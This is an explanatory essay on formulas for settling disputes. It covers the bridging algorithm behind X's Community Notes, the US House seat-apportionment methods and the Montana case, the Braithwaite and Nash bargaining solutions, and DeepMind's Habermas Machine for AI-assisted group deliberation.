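The model is built on the assumption that the disagreement worth bridging runs along one line, but its designers do not specify which one. Nobody has to tell the software what "left" means in Japan, which is a real advantage for a system meant to work across cultures. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether this advantage exists in practice. Using 1.88 million notes with 135 million ratings, up to March 2025, they compared the line the model learns with the politics of X accounts in 13 countries, which they estimated from the members of parliament each account follows.

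In all 13 countries the learned line ran close to the main national divide. Someone given one note from each side of zero, and knowing only the politics of the posts' authors, would match the notes to their sides about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The average for each country ranged from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. The divide was not always left against right; in Japan and Brazil it also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions.

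Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million raters and giving every rater and note a position on a second line. On ratings not used to fit the model, the second line cut the typical error by 6%, from 0.309 to 0.290 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a third line made almost no further difference. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and on Ukraine lie furthest along it. They also estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of the COVID and Ukraine notes. The second position improved these predictions more than the first did. This is good evidence for a second kind of disagreement, though they acknowledge that it does not prove the disagreement is about trust.

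The second divide affects which notes appear. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that split raters least on the second divide and 11.7% of those that split them most. Adding the second divide to the model would not automatically get the latter group published, because those notes would still score low on helpfulness. The designer would have to choose whether to require agreement across both divides, which would block more notes than now, or accept agreement across either one.

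Goyal and colleagues defend the single line by noting that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. They add that extra dimensions may pick up noise, since a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of all notes. The Congress figure covers only one country's legislature, and Andreou and Sirivianos cite work suggesting that strong parties can make votes fit a single line even when legislators differ on several issues. The worry about noise is fair, but the improvement on unseen ratings largely resolves it.

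The line between sides also depends on who rates the notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that a fifth of the raters cast roughly 80% of them. The most active raters were also markedly more polarised than the rest. When the researchers reran X's published code without some of these raters, a substantially different set of notes appeared, and whether a note appeared often depended on a few dozen users.

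Small language communities have the opposite problem, because they may have too few raters to ever produce the cross-side agreement that the formula requires. X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, against 10.85% worldwide, and the median Greek note received 19 ratings, against 37. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.68%. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi stayed below the world average, at 9.29%. The formula therefore seems to treat most languages alike when their notes get similar numbers of ratings.

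### Agreement as the mark of merit

Rewarding agreement across sides also assumes that such agreement is what makes a note good. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, X displayed only 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading and left 85% without a verdict. Notes about elections did worse than other notes from the same weeks in all four countries they checked.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
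|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams and impersonation, which no political side defends, reached 39%.

Some election notes presumably deserved to fail, but *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes accurate notes that X never displayed. In June 2026, posts on X alleged that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had updated the other leading candidates' totals a minute before his. Across the two updates, he gained more votes than either of his main rivals. Of 60 notes on the claim, 51 correctly explained that it was false. X displayed none of them, although nearly all had plenty of ratings. DiResta concludes that when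 one faction is motivated to believe a falsehood, its disagreement can veto the correction.

Whether this was a failure depends on the aim. If Community Notes exists to find notes that both sides can accept, it worked as designed, because no such note existed. But X also says it aims to create a better informed world, and by that aim it failed, because the requirement for agreement overrode accuracy. Letting either side veto a note is easier to defend in a dispute over values, such as religious dress in schools, because no county record could show that one side is mistaken.

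Requiring agreement does not produce equal results for the parties, either. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, compared Republicans with Democrats and found the Republicans were flagged twice as often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a smaller gap in the same direction. Among posts with proposed notes, 12.9% of those by right-leaning users ended up displaying a note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. They could examine only posts still online, and users often delete a post once a note appears under it, so part of this gap may reflect different rates of deletion. Neither figure shows that the algorithm is biased, because one party's supporters may post more misleading claims, and X displays a note only if it has some support from that party's side of the line.

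The rule may change the sides it measures. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch away from majority voting, which X announced to contributors in a banner. After the switch, contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps, even among those active in both periods. Yet the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. The study had no control group, and the program was growing at the time, so the new rule may not be the cause. Ten independent evaluators who judged 160 of the notes rated the later ones higher on average, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

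## Formulas for dividing what is in dispute

Once an arbiter knows who the parties are, it needs a rule for dividing what they want. In the United States, a formula has settled one such dispute since 1941. After the census every ten years, it divides the 435 seats in the House of Representatives among the 50 states, so one state can gain a seat only if another loses one. *Reapportionment, Nonapportionment* (2018) describes the process as a machine that runs by itself. The president sends Congress each state's population and the number of seats the formula gives it, and Congress does not need to vote.

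### How the seat formula works

The Constitution divides House seats among the states according to population and guarantees each state at least one. A state's exact share is almost never a whole number. In 1990, Montana's population entitled it to 1.40 seats and Washington's to 8.54, so the formula had to round both.

In 1792 Alexander Hamilton proposed rounding every share down and giving the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractions. Young (2001), in *Dividing the House*, shows with an example like this one that a state can lose a seat under this method when the house grows. Three states are entitled to 14.24, 2.41 and 4.35 seats in a house of 21. Rounding down fills 20 seats, and the last one goes to the state with 2.41, giving it 3. If the house grows to 22 seats, the shares become 14.92, 2.52 and 4.56. The two leftover seats now go to the other two states, and the state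 that had 3 seats drops to 2. In the 1880s, Alabama would have lost a seat in this way if the House had grown from 299 members to 300.

Congress eventually gave up Hamilton's method because of this paradox. Some formulas are defective, and Congress could reject this one without taking sides between large and small states, since nobody had a theory of representation under which Alabama deserved to lose that seat.

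The formulas that avoid the paradox divide every state's population by the same number, round the results, and adjust that number until the seats add up to 435. They differ in where they start rounding up. Daniel Webster's method, which Congress first used in the 1840s, rounds up at the halfway point. James Dean, who had taught Webster, proposed rounding up at the harmonic mean of the two nearest whole numbers, which is their product divided by their average. The method in use today, which the statistician Joseph Hill devised and the mathematician Edward Huntington refined, rounds up at the geometric mean of the two numbers, which is the square root of their product.

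Between 1 and 2 seats, the cutoffs are 1.50 for Webster, 1.41 for Huntington-Hill and 1.33 for Dean. Between 8 and 9 seats they are 8.50, 8.49 and 8.47. The choice between these methods therefore matters most to small states.

Officials can get the same result by handing out the seats one at a time. After giving every state one seat, they divide each state's population by the cutoff for its next seat and give that seat to the state with the highest result. In 1990, the seat that Montana and Washington both wanted would have been Montana's second or Washington's ninth:

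| Method | Montana's claim to a 2nd seat | Washington's claim to a 9th seat | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | 602,741 | 577,049 | Montana |
| Huntington-Hill | 568,270 | 576,049 | Washington |
| Webster | 535,770 | 575,052 | Washington |

### Montana's second seat

Montana had two seats before the 1990 census and one after it. The state sued, arguing that Dean's method would have treated its voters more equally. Switching to Dean's method would have moved only one seat, from Washington to Montana.

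As the Supreme Court explained in its 1992 ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, each formula is the best one by its own measure of inequality. Under Dean's method, moving a seat from one state to another never reduces the difference between their average district sizes. Webster's method has the same property for the difference in each person's share of a representative. Huntington-Hill has it for ratios, and it makes no difference whether the ratio compares district sizes or shares. Montana had 803,655 people and Washington 4,887,941, which gives these figures:

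| | Montana 1, Washington 9 | Montana 2, Washington 8 |
|---|---|---|
| People per seat in Montana | 803,655 | 401,828 |
| People per seat in Washington | 543,105 | 610,993 |
| Difference in district size (Dean) | 260,550 | 209,165 |
| Larger district divided by smaller (Huntington-Hill) | 1.48 | 1.52 |
| Difference in seats per million people (Webster) | 0.60 | 0.85 |

A second seat for Montana brings its districts about 51,000 people closer in size to Washington's, but it increases the relative difference. The absolute difference falls from 260,550 people to 209,165. Because the smaller district also shrinks, that difference rises from 48% of Washington's original district size to 52% of Montana's new one.

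A three-judge court ruled for Montana by two votes to one, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Stevens wrote that "neither mathematical analysis nor constitutional interpretation provides a conclusive answer" to the question of which measure was better. The Court left the choice to Congress, which had apparently made it in good faith. Stevens added that a fixed rule serves the public well by avoiding partisan controversy, as long as people can still challenge or change it.

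Everyone in the case wanted equal representation, but that goal did not determine who should get the seat. Phillips-Brown found the same kind of gap in the idea of relevance. Massachusetts sued at about the same time and argued for Webster's method, which would have given it an eleventh seat. Each state thought the measure of inequality that favoured it was the only proper one.

Massachusetts defended its measure by arguing that making district sizes as equal as possible treats representatives equally, whereas the Constitution is concerned with treating citizens equally, and each citizen has a share of a representative. That is a fair argument for comparing shares, but it doesn't establish whether to compare them by subtraction, as Webster's method does, or by division, as Huntington-Hill does.

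### Who gained when Congress chose the formula

After the 1940 census, the Webster and Huntington-Hill formulas differed on one seat. Huntington-Hill gave it to Arkansas, a Democratic state, while Webster gave it to Michigan, which leaned Republican. Democrats controlled Congress. Voteview's *77th Congress > House > Vote 11* records that the House adopted Huntington-Hill by 210 votes to 142 in February 1941. According to the Supreme Court's ruling, the vote followed party lines, except that Michigan's Democrats opposed the bill.

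This had precedents. Young reports that Congress adopted Thomas Jefferson's method, which rounds every fraction down, largely because it gave Jefferson's home state, Virginia, another seat. John Quincy Adams proposed rounding every fraction up, which would have saved a couple of seats for his native New England.

So an outside value probably influenced the choice of formula in 1941, but that doesn't mean the formula has favoured Democrats since. The calculation doesn't refer to party, and even Montana did not claim that it systematically helped any party. A legislature can use the latest census results to pick the formula that suits it now, but it can't know which party that formula will help in fifty years.

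Michel Balinski and Peyton Young argued that Huntington-Hill is biased in another way, towards small states. Young calculated how each method would have divided the seats at every census from 1790 to 2000. He left out states entitled to less than half a seat, since the Constitution gives them one anyway, and sorted the rest into large, middle and small. He compared representatives per person in the large and small groups. Averaged over time, Huntington-Hill favoured the small states by 3% to 4%, and only Webster's method came close to treating the groups alike.

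In the Massachusetts case, the federal government's lawyers replied that Young had left out too few states. The Constitution also guarantees a whole seat to a state entitled to only 0.7 of one, so counting that state makes any method look generous to small states. When the lawyers left out every state entitled to less than one seat, the average bias of Huntington-Hill over the censuses up to 1970 fell from 3.4% to 1.8%, while Webster's went from 0.3% in favour of small states to 0.9% in favour of large ones. Young's side answered that a state entitled to 0.9 seats at one census and 1.1 at the next would get one seat both times, which is fair overall, but the government's method would count only the census at which the state got less than its share.

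The judges in Massachusetts thought the government's cutoff was reasonable and found that most of the evidence of bias disappeared under it. They were right that the size of the bias depends on the cutoff. But even under the government's cutoff, Webster's bias was only half as large as Huntington-Hill's, so Young's case was weaker than he claimed, though not wrong.

Hyman and Tideman (2022) define even-handedness differently. They put states in the same "family" if their shares round down to the same whole number. Their "impartial" methods give two families with the same total population the same number of seats, even if one consists of a few large states and the other of many small ones. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy notes that mathematicians do not agree that Huntington-Hill is the best method available.

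### The pianist and the trumpeter

A seat in the House is worth one vote whichever state holds it, but in most political disputes the parties value the same thing differently, and a formula needs some way to represent that. In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed using game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, to arbitrate such disputes. The published version, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955), applies it to two neighbours who can hear each other through the wall. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet.

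Every evening has four possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the value of each to the two men, on scales that run from 0 for a man's worst outcome to 1 for his best:

| Outcome | Value to Luke | Value to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

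The numbers come from choices between gambles. Luke's 1/2 means he would be equally happy to listen to Matthew all evening or to toss a coin between playing alone and both of them playing at once. This method measures how strongly Luke prefers one outcome to another, but it does not show whether his 1/2 represents as much satisfaction as a 1/2 on Matthew's scale. To compare them, an arbitrator needs a standard of interpersonal comparison, a rate at which one person's gain counts against another's.

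Braithwaite thought he had found a natural exchange rate between the two men's scales. As Suppes explains in his 1958 review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, each man has a cautious strategy, which guarantees him as much as possible whatever his neighbour does, and another that holds his neighbour down to as little as possible. Braithwaite assumed that the two men benefit equally when each switches from the cautious strategy to the other while his neighbour stays cautious. With the values in the table, this makes one unit on Matthew's scale worth 1.2 units on Luke's.

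The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no settlement. Here both men play and neither enjoys it, which is worth 0 to Luke and 1/9 to Matthew. Braithwaite's solution divides the evenings so that both gain equally from that point, using his rate of exchange between their two scales. Luke should play on 17 evenings out of every 43 and Matthew on 26. Luke's average value then rises from 0 to 0.698, which is worth 0.581 on Matthew's scale, and Matthew's rises from 0.111 to 0.693, also a gain of 0.581.

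Lucas (1959), in *Moralists and Gamesmen*, observed that Aristotle had described a just share only as neither too much nor too little, while Braithwaite could use a numerical scale to ask exactly how much a fair share is. Braithwaite's answer is exact, but Suppes was not sure that anyone would accept it, because the argument for the rate of exchange was mostly geometrical and the neighbours might not care about geometry. He thought people should be very sceptical of any "natural" unit for comparing satisfaction unless it followed from simpler principles.

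### Rewarding threats

Matthew gets nine more evenings than Luke because he minds the noise less. He prefers both of them playing at once to silence, and Luke prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, which would hurt Luke more than him. Rawls objected in 1958 that this has nothing to do with fairness. He changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke is playing. Matthew then loses nothing when they both play, so he has nothing to gain from a settlement and no reason to give up any evenings. Braithwaite's analysis would make it fair for him to drum as often as he liked.

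The verdict depends on the disagreement point even more than Rawls's example suggests. Suppose the building's rules forbid both instruments until the neighbours agree, so that the disagreement point is silence. Everything else stays the same, including Braithwaite's rate of exchange. The same calculation now gives Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17, exactly reversing their shares.

The philosopher Brian Barry made two objections. The first, as summarized in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 127*, is that agreements for mutual benefit inherit any inequality between the parties when they began to bargain. Free agreement is not enough to make a settlement just. The settlement has to rest on principles that nobody would have reason to reject if the parties were morally equal. The second, in Barry (1979), is that Braithwaite and his rivals all tried to divide satisfaction when they should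 have divided opportunity. Luke tolerates the trumpet better than Matthew tolerates the piano, and Braithwaite's solution gives him fewer evenings to play as a result. If what matters is the opportunity to play, it's hard to see why Luke's tolerance should count against him.

Matthew's strength does not justify giving him 26 evenings. A defender of Braithwaite could reply that arbitrators have to deal with people as they are, and that Matthew will not keep to a settlement that ignores his strength. But any division of the evenings is better for both men than playing at the same time. Even if Luke played every evening and Matthew never did, Matthew would get 2/9, which is twice what he gets when they both play. Matthew's threat therefore gives both men a reason to settle, but it doesn't support one division over another unless the arbitrator decides that it should.

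### Nash's conditions

Braithwaite's rate of exchange was the weakest part of his method, and the mathematician John Nash had already shown in 1950 how to do without one. Nash looked for a rule that met four conditions.

1. **Efficiency:** no other available settlement would be better for one party without being worse for the other.
2. **Symmetry:** if two parties swap places in every relevant respect, their outcomes swap too.
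3. **Scale invariance:** multiplying all of one party's values by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which settlement the rule selects.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the rule did not select does not change its choice.

Nash proved that the only rule meeting all four conditions is to choose the settlement with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a different fourth condition, which also singles out Nash's rule when there can be more than two parties. It requires that once the rule has divided the benefits, applying it again within a smaller group of the parties should not change their shares. Game theorists still use Nash's rule more than any other, and some philosophers, including Ken Binmore, have built theories of justice on it.

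### Four rules applied to one dispute

Suppose the two provinces from the river case are negotiating a package of joint works. Let *a* be the benefit to the upstream province and *b* the benefit to the downstream province. A package is available if *a* + 2*b* is at most 12, *a* is at most 8, and neither benefit is negative. If the talks fail, each province gets 0.

Nash's rule maximises *a* × *b*. An efficient package uses the whole 12, so *b* = (12 − *a*)/2, and the product *a*(12 − *a*)/2 is largest when *a* is 6. The upstream province gets 6 and the downstream province 3.

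The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, named after two game theorists who published it in 1975, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The upstream province could get at most 8 and the downstream province at most 6. The largest fraction available to both is 60%, so they get 4.8 and 3.6.

The equal-gains rule makes *a* and *b* equal and as large as possible, which gives 4 to each. The greatest-sum rule maximises *a* + *b*. Every unit the downstream province gives up adds two to the upstream province's benefit, so the sum is greatest when *a* is at its limit of 8, which leaves *b* at 2.

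| Rule | Upstream | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4.8 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Nash | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Greatest sum | 8 | 2 | 10 |

All four rules satisfy symmetry. If the provinces traded places, so that 2*a* + *b* could be at most 12 and *b* at most 8, every rule would give each province what the other gets now. None of them names a province, and a government could truthfully call any of them impartial. Yet the upstream province's benefit doubles from the top row to the bottom. Symmetry prevents a rule from favouring the upstream province as such, but still allows it to favour whichever party can turn the works into more benefit.

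### What each rule assumes

The equal-gains and greatest-sum rules both need a standard of interpersonal comparison. Suppose an economist decides that each unit of the downstream province's benefit should count three times, perhaps because its people are poorer, while the works themselves stay the same. In the original units, the equal-gains rule now gives the upstream province 7.2 and the downstream province 2.4, because the downstream province needs fewer units to gain as much. The greatest-sum rule, which gave the upstream province 8 and the downstream province 2, now gives them 0 and 6. Giving more weight to the poor can therefore reduce their benefits or give them all the benefits, depending on the rule.

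Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky select the same packages as before, because multiplying one party's values has no effect on them. Using either rule is not neutral, because it means deciding to ignore how much each province needs the benefit. If the downstream province needs its share for drinking water and the upstream province needs its own for golf courses, neither rule can give the drinking water more weight.

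The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules differ on whether the most a party could get should affect its share. Suppose engineers discover that the upstream province can't get more than 6 from any package. Nash's rule still selects 6 and 3, since that package remains available. The two provinces now have the same maximum, so Kalai-Smorodinsky gives them 4 each. The upstream province loses 0.8 because outcomes it wouldn't have received anyway are no longer possible. People who think a party's potential gives it a claim will find this reasonable, and others will find it bizarre.

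Nash's rule can also, oddly, give a party less after its options improve. In a different negotiation, suppose the provinces can choose packages worth 8 to the upstream province and 0 to the downstream one, 6 to each, or 0 and 8, and can also mix them. Nash's rule selects 6 each, which has the highest product, 36. A new canal then makes possible a package worth 8 to the upstream province and 5.5 to the downstream one. With mixtures, the downstream province can now get at least as much as before for any given benefit to its neighbour. But Nash's rule selects the new package, because its product is 44, and the downstream province loses half a unit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give both provinces about 6.1.

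The rules also give different results for the musicians. In a cycle of 43 evenings, Luke would get 17 under Braithwaite's solution, about 16 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and only 3 under Nash. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no rule has every property that seems desirable, so anyone who chooses a rule has to make a normative judgement about which properties to give up.

### Choosing the disagreement point

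Now suppose the upstream province could get a benefit of 2 on its own if the talks failed, while the downstream province would still get 0. The available packages are the same as in the original example, but three of the four rules select a different package than before.

| Rule | No fallback for either | Upstream fallback of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4 and 4 | 5.33 and 3.33 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4.8 and 3.6 | 5.75 and 3.13 |
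| Nash | 6 and 3 | 7 and 2.5 |
| Greatest sum | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |

The greatest-sum rule ignores the disagreement point, so its recommendation stays the same when that point changes. Threats therefore cannot influence the result, but the rule may recommend a settlement that is worse for one party than having no deal. If the downstream province could get 3 on its own, the rule would still give it 2.

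In a real dispute, somebody has to choose the disagreement point, and there may be several candidates. Suppose both provinces value each of the river's 100 units of water equally. If the baseline is that neither owns any water, then Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal gains all give them 50 each. If the baseline is present use, nothing is left to divide and the split stays at 60 to 40. If the upstream province threatens to let 30 of its neighbour's 40 units run to waste, the baseline becomes 60 and 10. The rules then give each province half of the 30 units that an agreement would save, so the upstream province ends up with 75, a gain of 15 units that comes from its ability to destroy water it could not use.

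Some philosophers accept bargaining as a model of justice but restrict what can go into the disagreement point. David Gauthier, who defended a rule equivalent to Kalai-Smorodinsky for two parties, excluded advantages that people hold only because they made others worse off. His restriction would rule out the threat to waste water. It might also rule out part of the 60 units, depending on whether the upstream province made its neighbour worse off when it began to take them, which the provinces are likely to disagree about.

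Otsuka (2025) writes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls, in his later work, still rejected distribution by threat advantage and held that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls measured gains against an equal division of income and wealth.

An arbitrator can't always ignore power, however. The upstream province already takes 60 units, so it would be better off walking away than accepting 50. A mediator who needs its signature has to offer it at least 60, but does not have to divide the water by measuring each province's gains over present use. If new reservoirs added 20 units to the river, an equal division of the total would give each province 60, and both could accept it. Dividing only the gains equally would give the upstream province 70 and the downstream province 50. An arbitrator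 whose decision is binding does not have to guarantee the upstream province even its present 60.

### Whether these judgements are cultural

Most of the judgements in these formulas are clearly contestable, but the evidence that they are cultural is much weaker. Montana and Massachusetts appealed to the same Constitution but disagreed about how to measure inequality because they wanted different seats. Braithwaite and Rawls were both English-speaking academic philosophers writing in the same decade, yet they came to opposite conclusions about threats.

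A party who loses under Nash's rule therefore can't object that the rule is culturally foreign merely because Nash was American. The party would need evidence that people in its own society reject the rule's assumptions more often than people elsewhere do. Such evidence could plausibly be found against the greatest-sum and equal-gains rules, since societies may well differ in how much they value equality compared with total benefit.

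All four rules use only two kinds of information, what each party would get from the available settlements and what it would get without one, and this restriction is a better candidate for a cultural judgement. Need, past contribution and ancestral claims don't count unless the designer builds them into those numbers. The per-person rule for the river and the guarantee of one House seat per state also determine who has a claim before any calculation, and a society that assigns claims to clans or to the dead might not accept either.

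The numbers may be impossible to get. The usual way to measure how much Luke values an outcome is to find a gamble that he likes exactly as much, which works only if such a gamble exists. Suppose a community that holds the river sacred would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of losing it, whatever the prize. No finite number can then represent what the river is worth to that community compared with money or irrigation. The designer can give the river a very high value, but any finite value wrongly implies that the community would accept some chance of losing the river for a large enough prize.

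## Combining many opinions into one statement

Formulas for dividing water or evenings need numbers, but the parties to a dispute over religious dress in schools have only opinions, usually with reasons. A language model can read those opinions and draft a statement that everyone might sign. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine tries to do this. Its designers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their account, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree.

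### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine on small groups, usually of five people, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each group considered a question about British policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member spent five minutes writing a private opinion of up to 200 words.

One language model read all the opinions and drafted candidate statements for the group. Another, the reward model, predicted from each person's opinion how much that person would agree with each candidate. The software turned these predictions into a predicted ranking for each person, and a voting rule picked the winner. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the software drew 16 candidates for each simulated election, kept the winner, and repeated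 the process until it had four statements to show the group. The members then ranked those four themselves, and the same voting rule chose one.

Each member then wrote a private critique of the winning statement. The machine drafted new statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the group ranked those too. Finally, each member chose between the first winner and the revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes.

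The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes none does, because the majorities run in a circle. Suppose nine people rank statements A, B and C:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, then B, then C |
| 3 | B, then C, then A |
| 2 | C, then A, then B |

Statement A beats statement B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. With three statements, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest majority in the circle, which here is C's over A, so A wins. The designers wanted a rule under which near-identical statements do not split the vote, which matters when a language model can easily write ten versions of the same sentence.

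### The 2024 experiments

The experiments involved 5,734 people, all in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

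That is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, and these qualities matter more than clarity for an arbitrator.

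Groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge. But groups also converged after rounds in which the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be private mediation rather than AI.

The team then measured how much weight the statements gave to minorities. A program converted every opinion and statement into numbers and placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". If the majority's opinions average 1 on the line and the minority's average 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The initial statements gave minorities an average weight of 0.29, which matched the minorities' average size, 29%. After the critiques, the average rose to 0.36.

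These figures are good evidence that the machine's statements did not routinely leave out dissenting views. But they are averages, so some groups may have received a statement that left out the minority's views completely. The measure also covers only the position a statement takes, so a text midway between yes and no on a ban can still describe the issue in terms that only one side would use.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people representative of the UK population. On several questions, opinion across the groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers tested whether bias in the machine's statements could explain these shifts. They found no statistically significant link between the slant of the statements and the movement in opinion, but the estimate was slightly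 positive and the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Tessler and colleagues had evidence only from the UK, though they saw no reason to think their results depended on anything specific to that country. People in other societies may be less willing to write frank political opinions for a company's software.

The machine's designers assess it more cautiously in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. The machine also depends on people reporting their views sincerely, and nobody yet knows whether they would do so when a real policy was at stake.

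### What the aggregation rule decides

Suppose Anna and Ben support a ban on religious dress in schools and Carla opposes it. They score three possible statements, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement:

| Statement | Anna | Ben | Carla | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 9 | 9 | 1 | **19** | 1 | 81 |
| Each school decides | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | **6** | 216 |
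| Ban with exemptions | 7 | 7 | 4.5 | 18.5 | 4.5 | **220.5** |

Maximising the sum of the three people's scores results in the full ban. Maximising the lowest score leaves the decision to each school, and maximising the product results in the ban with exemptions. The people's opinions are the same in each case, so the different outcomes are due only to the choice of rule.

The Schulze method uses only the order in which people rank the statements. Anna and Ben both rank the full ban first, so it beats each alternative by two votes to one. It would still win even if Carla's score for it fell to zero.

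In 2022, DeepMind researchers tried score-based rules in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, ranging from one that counted everyone's predicted agreement equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Tessler and colleagues later said such rules rest on the "questionable assumption" that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's, and that people might exaggerate their feelings to gain influence. The Habermas Machine therefore converts its predicted scores into rankings, which leave out how strongly each person feels.

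### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow identified a separate problem with combining rankings. He looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single collective ranking, and he set two conditions. If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking must put X above Y. And whether X or Y comes higher must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that a rule can meet both conditions only by making one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

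The Schulze method can reverse its ranking of two options when a losing third option is withdrawn. For the nine people who ranked A, B and C, it puts A above C. If B is withdrawn, C beats A by 5 to 4, even though nobody's opinion of A or C has changed. Simple majority voting avoids this fault because it compares A and C without regard to B, but for these nine people it produces a circle instead of a ranking.

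The theorem rules out a perfect method based on rankings alone, but it does not show that all voting rules are equally bad or that collective choices are meaningless. A designer has to decide which condition to give up, and a government that calls its voting rule neutral because it is purely mathematical has still made that decision. Dropping the second condition, as the Schulze method does, also gives some power to whoever or whatever writes the list of options, which in the Habermas Machine is a language model.

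Using scores can avoid this problem. When a rule adds up everyone's scores, how the group ranks the full ban against the ban with exemptions depends only on the scores for those two statements. The rule also ranks one statement above another if everyone scores it higher, and it makes nobody a dictator. But adding Anna's 9 to Carla's 1 makes sense only if a point means the same to both of them.

Suppose Carla doubles all her scores, to 2, 12 and 9. Her opinions have not changed, but letting each school decide now has the highest sum, 24. The winner under the lowest-score rule also changes, to the ban with exemptions. The product rule, like Nash's bargaining rule, isn't affected by the doubling, but the product rule does depend on where her scale starts. If she adds 5 to each of her original scores, the full ban has the highest product.

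The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if a rule must ignore all such stretching and shifting of each person's scale. So scores help only if the designer assumes that people's scales are comparable in some respect. Braithwaite needed the same kind of assumption to divide the evenings between the pianist and the trumpeter.

This assumption could carry a cultural bias. If people in one community usually give extreme scores and people in another prefer moderate ones, adding up the scores gives the first community more influence. Rankings remove that advantage, but they aren't neutral either, because they treat Carla's strong objection to the full ban as though it were a mild preference.

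### Choices made before the vote

The voting rule can choose only from the candidate statements the first model writes. The designers say that in 2024 they prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the candidates varied or representative. If every candidate treats religious dress as a matter of individual rights, no voting rule can select one that treats it as a duty to God. Tessler and colleagues think the candidates should reflect the range of opinion in the group. They admit this is hard to measure, because common ground often lies in a framing nobody started with.

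The reward model can misjudge what people want, so the simulated election can count preferences they don't hold. The designers note that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who express themselves most naturally in non-standard English or in another language. Articulate people would then have more influence than others, even though the voting rule gives everyone one vote. The real vote that follows limits the effect of these errors, but only among the four statements that survived the simulated election.

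More data could reduce these errors if it comes from the right people. The designers' small, dated reward model did better than a much larger general-purpose one because they trained it on human preferences collected for this task. Those preferences came from UK residents, and too few of them were over 65. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions made about them so they can correct mistakes.

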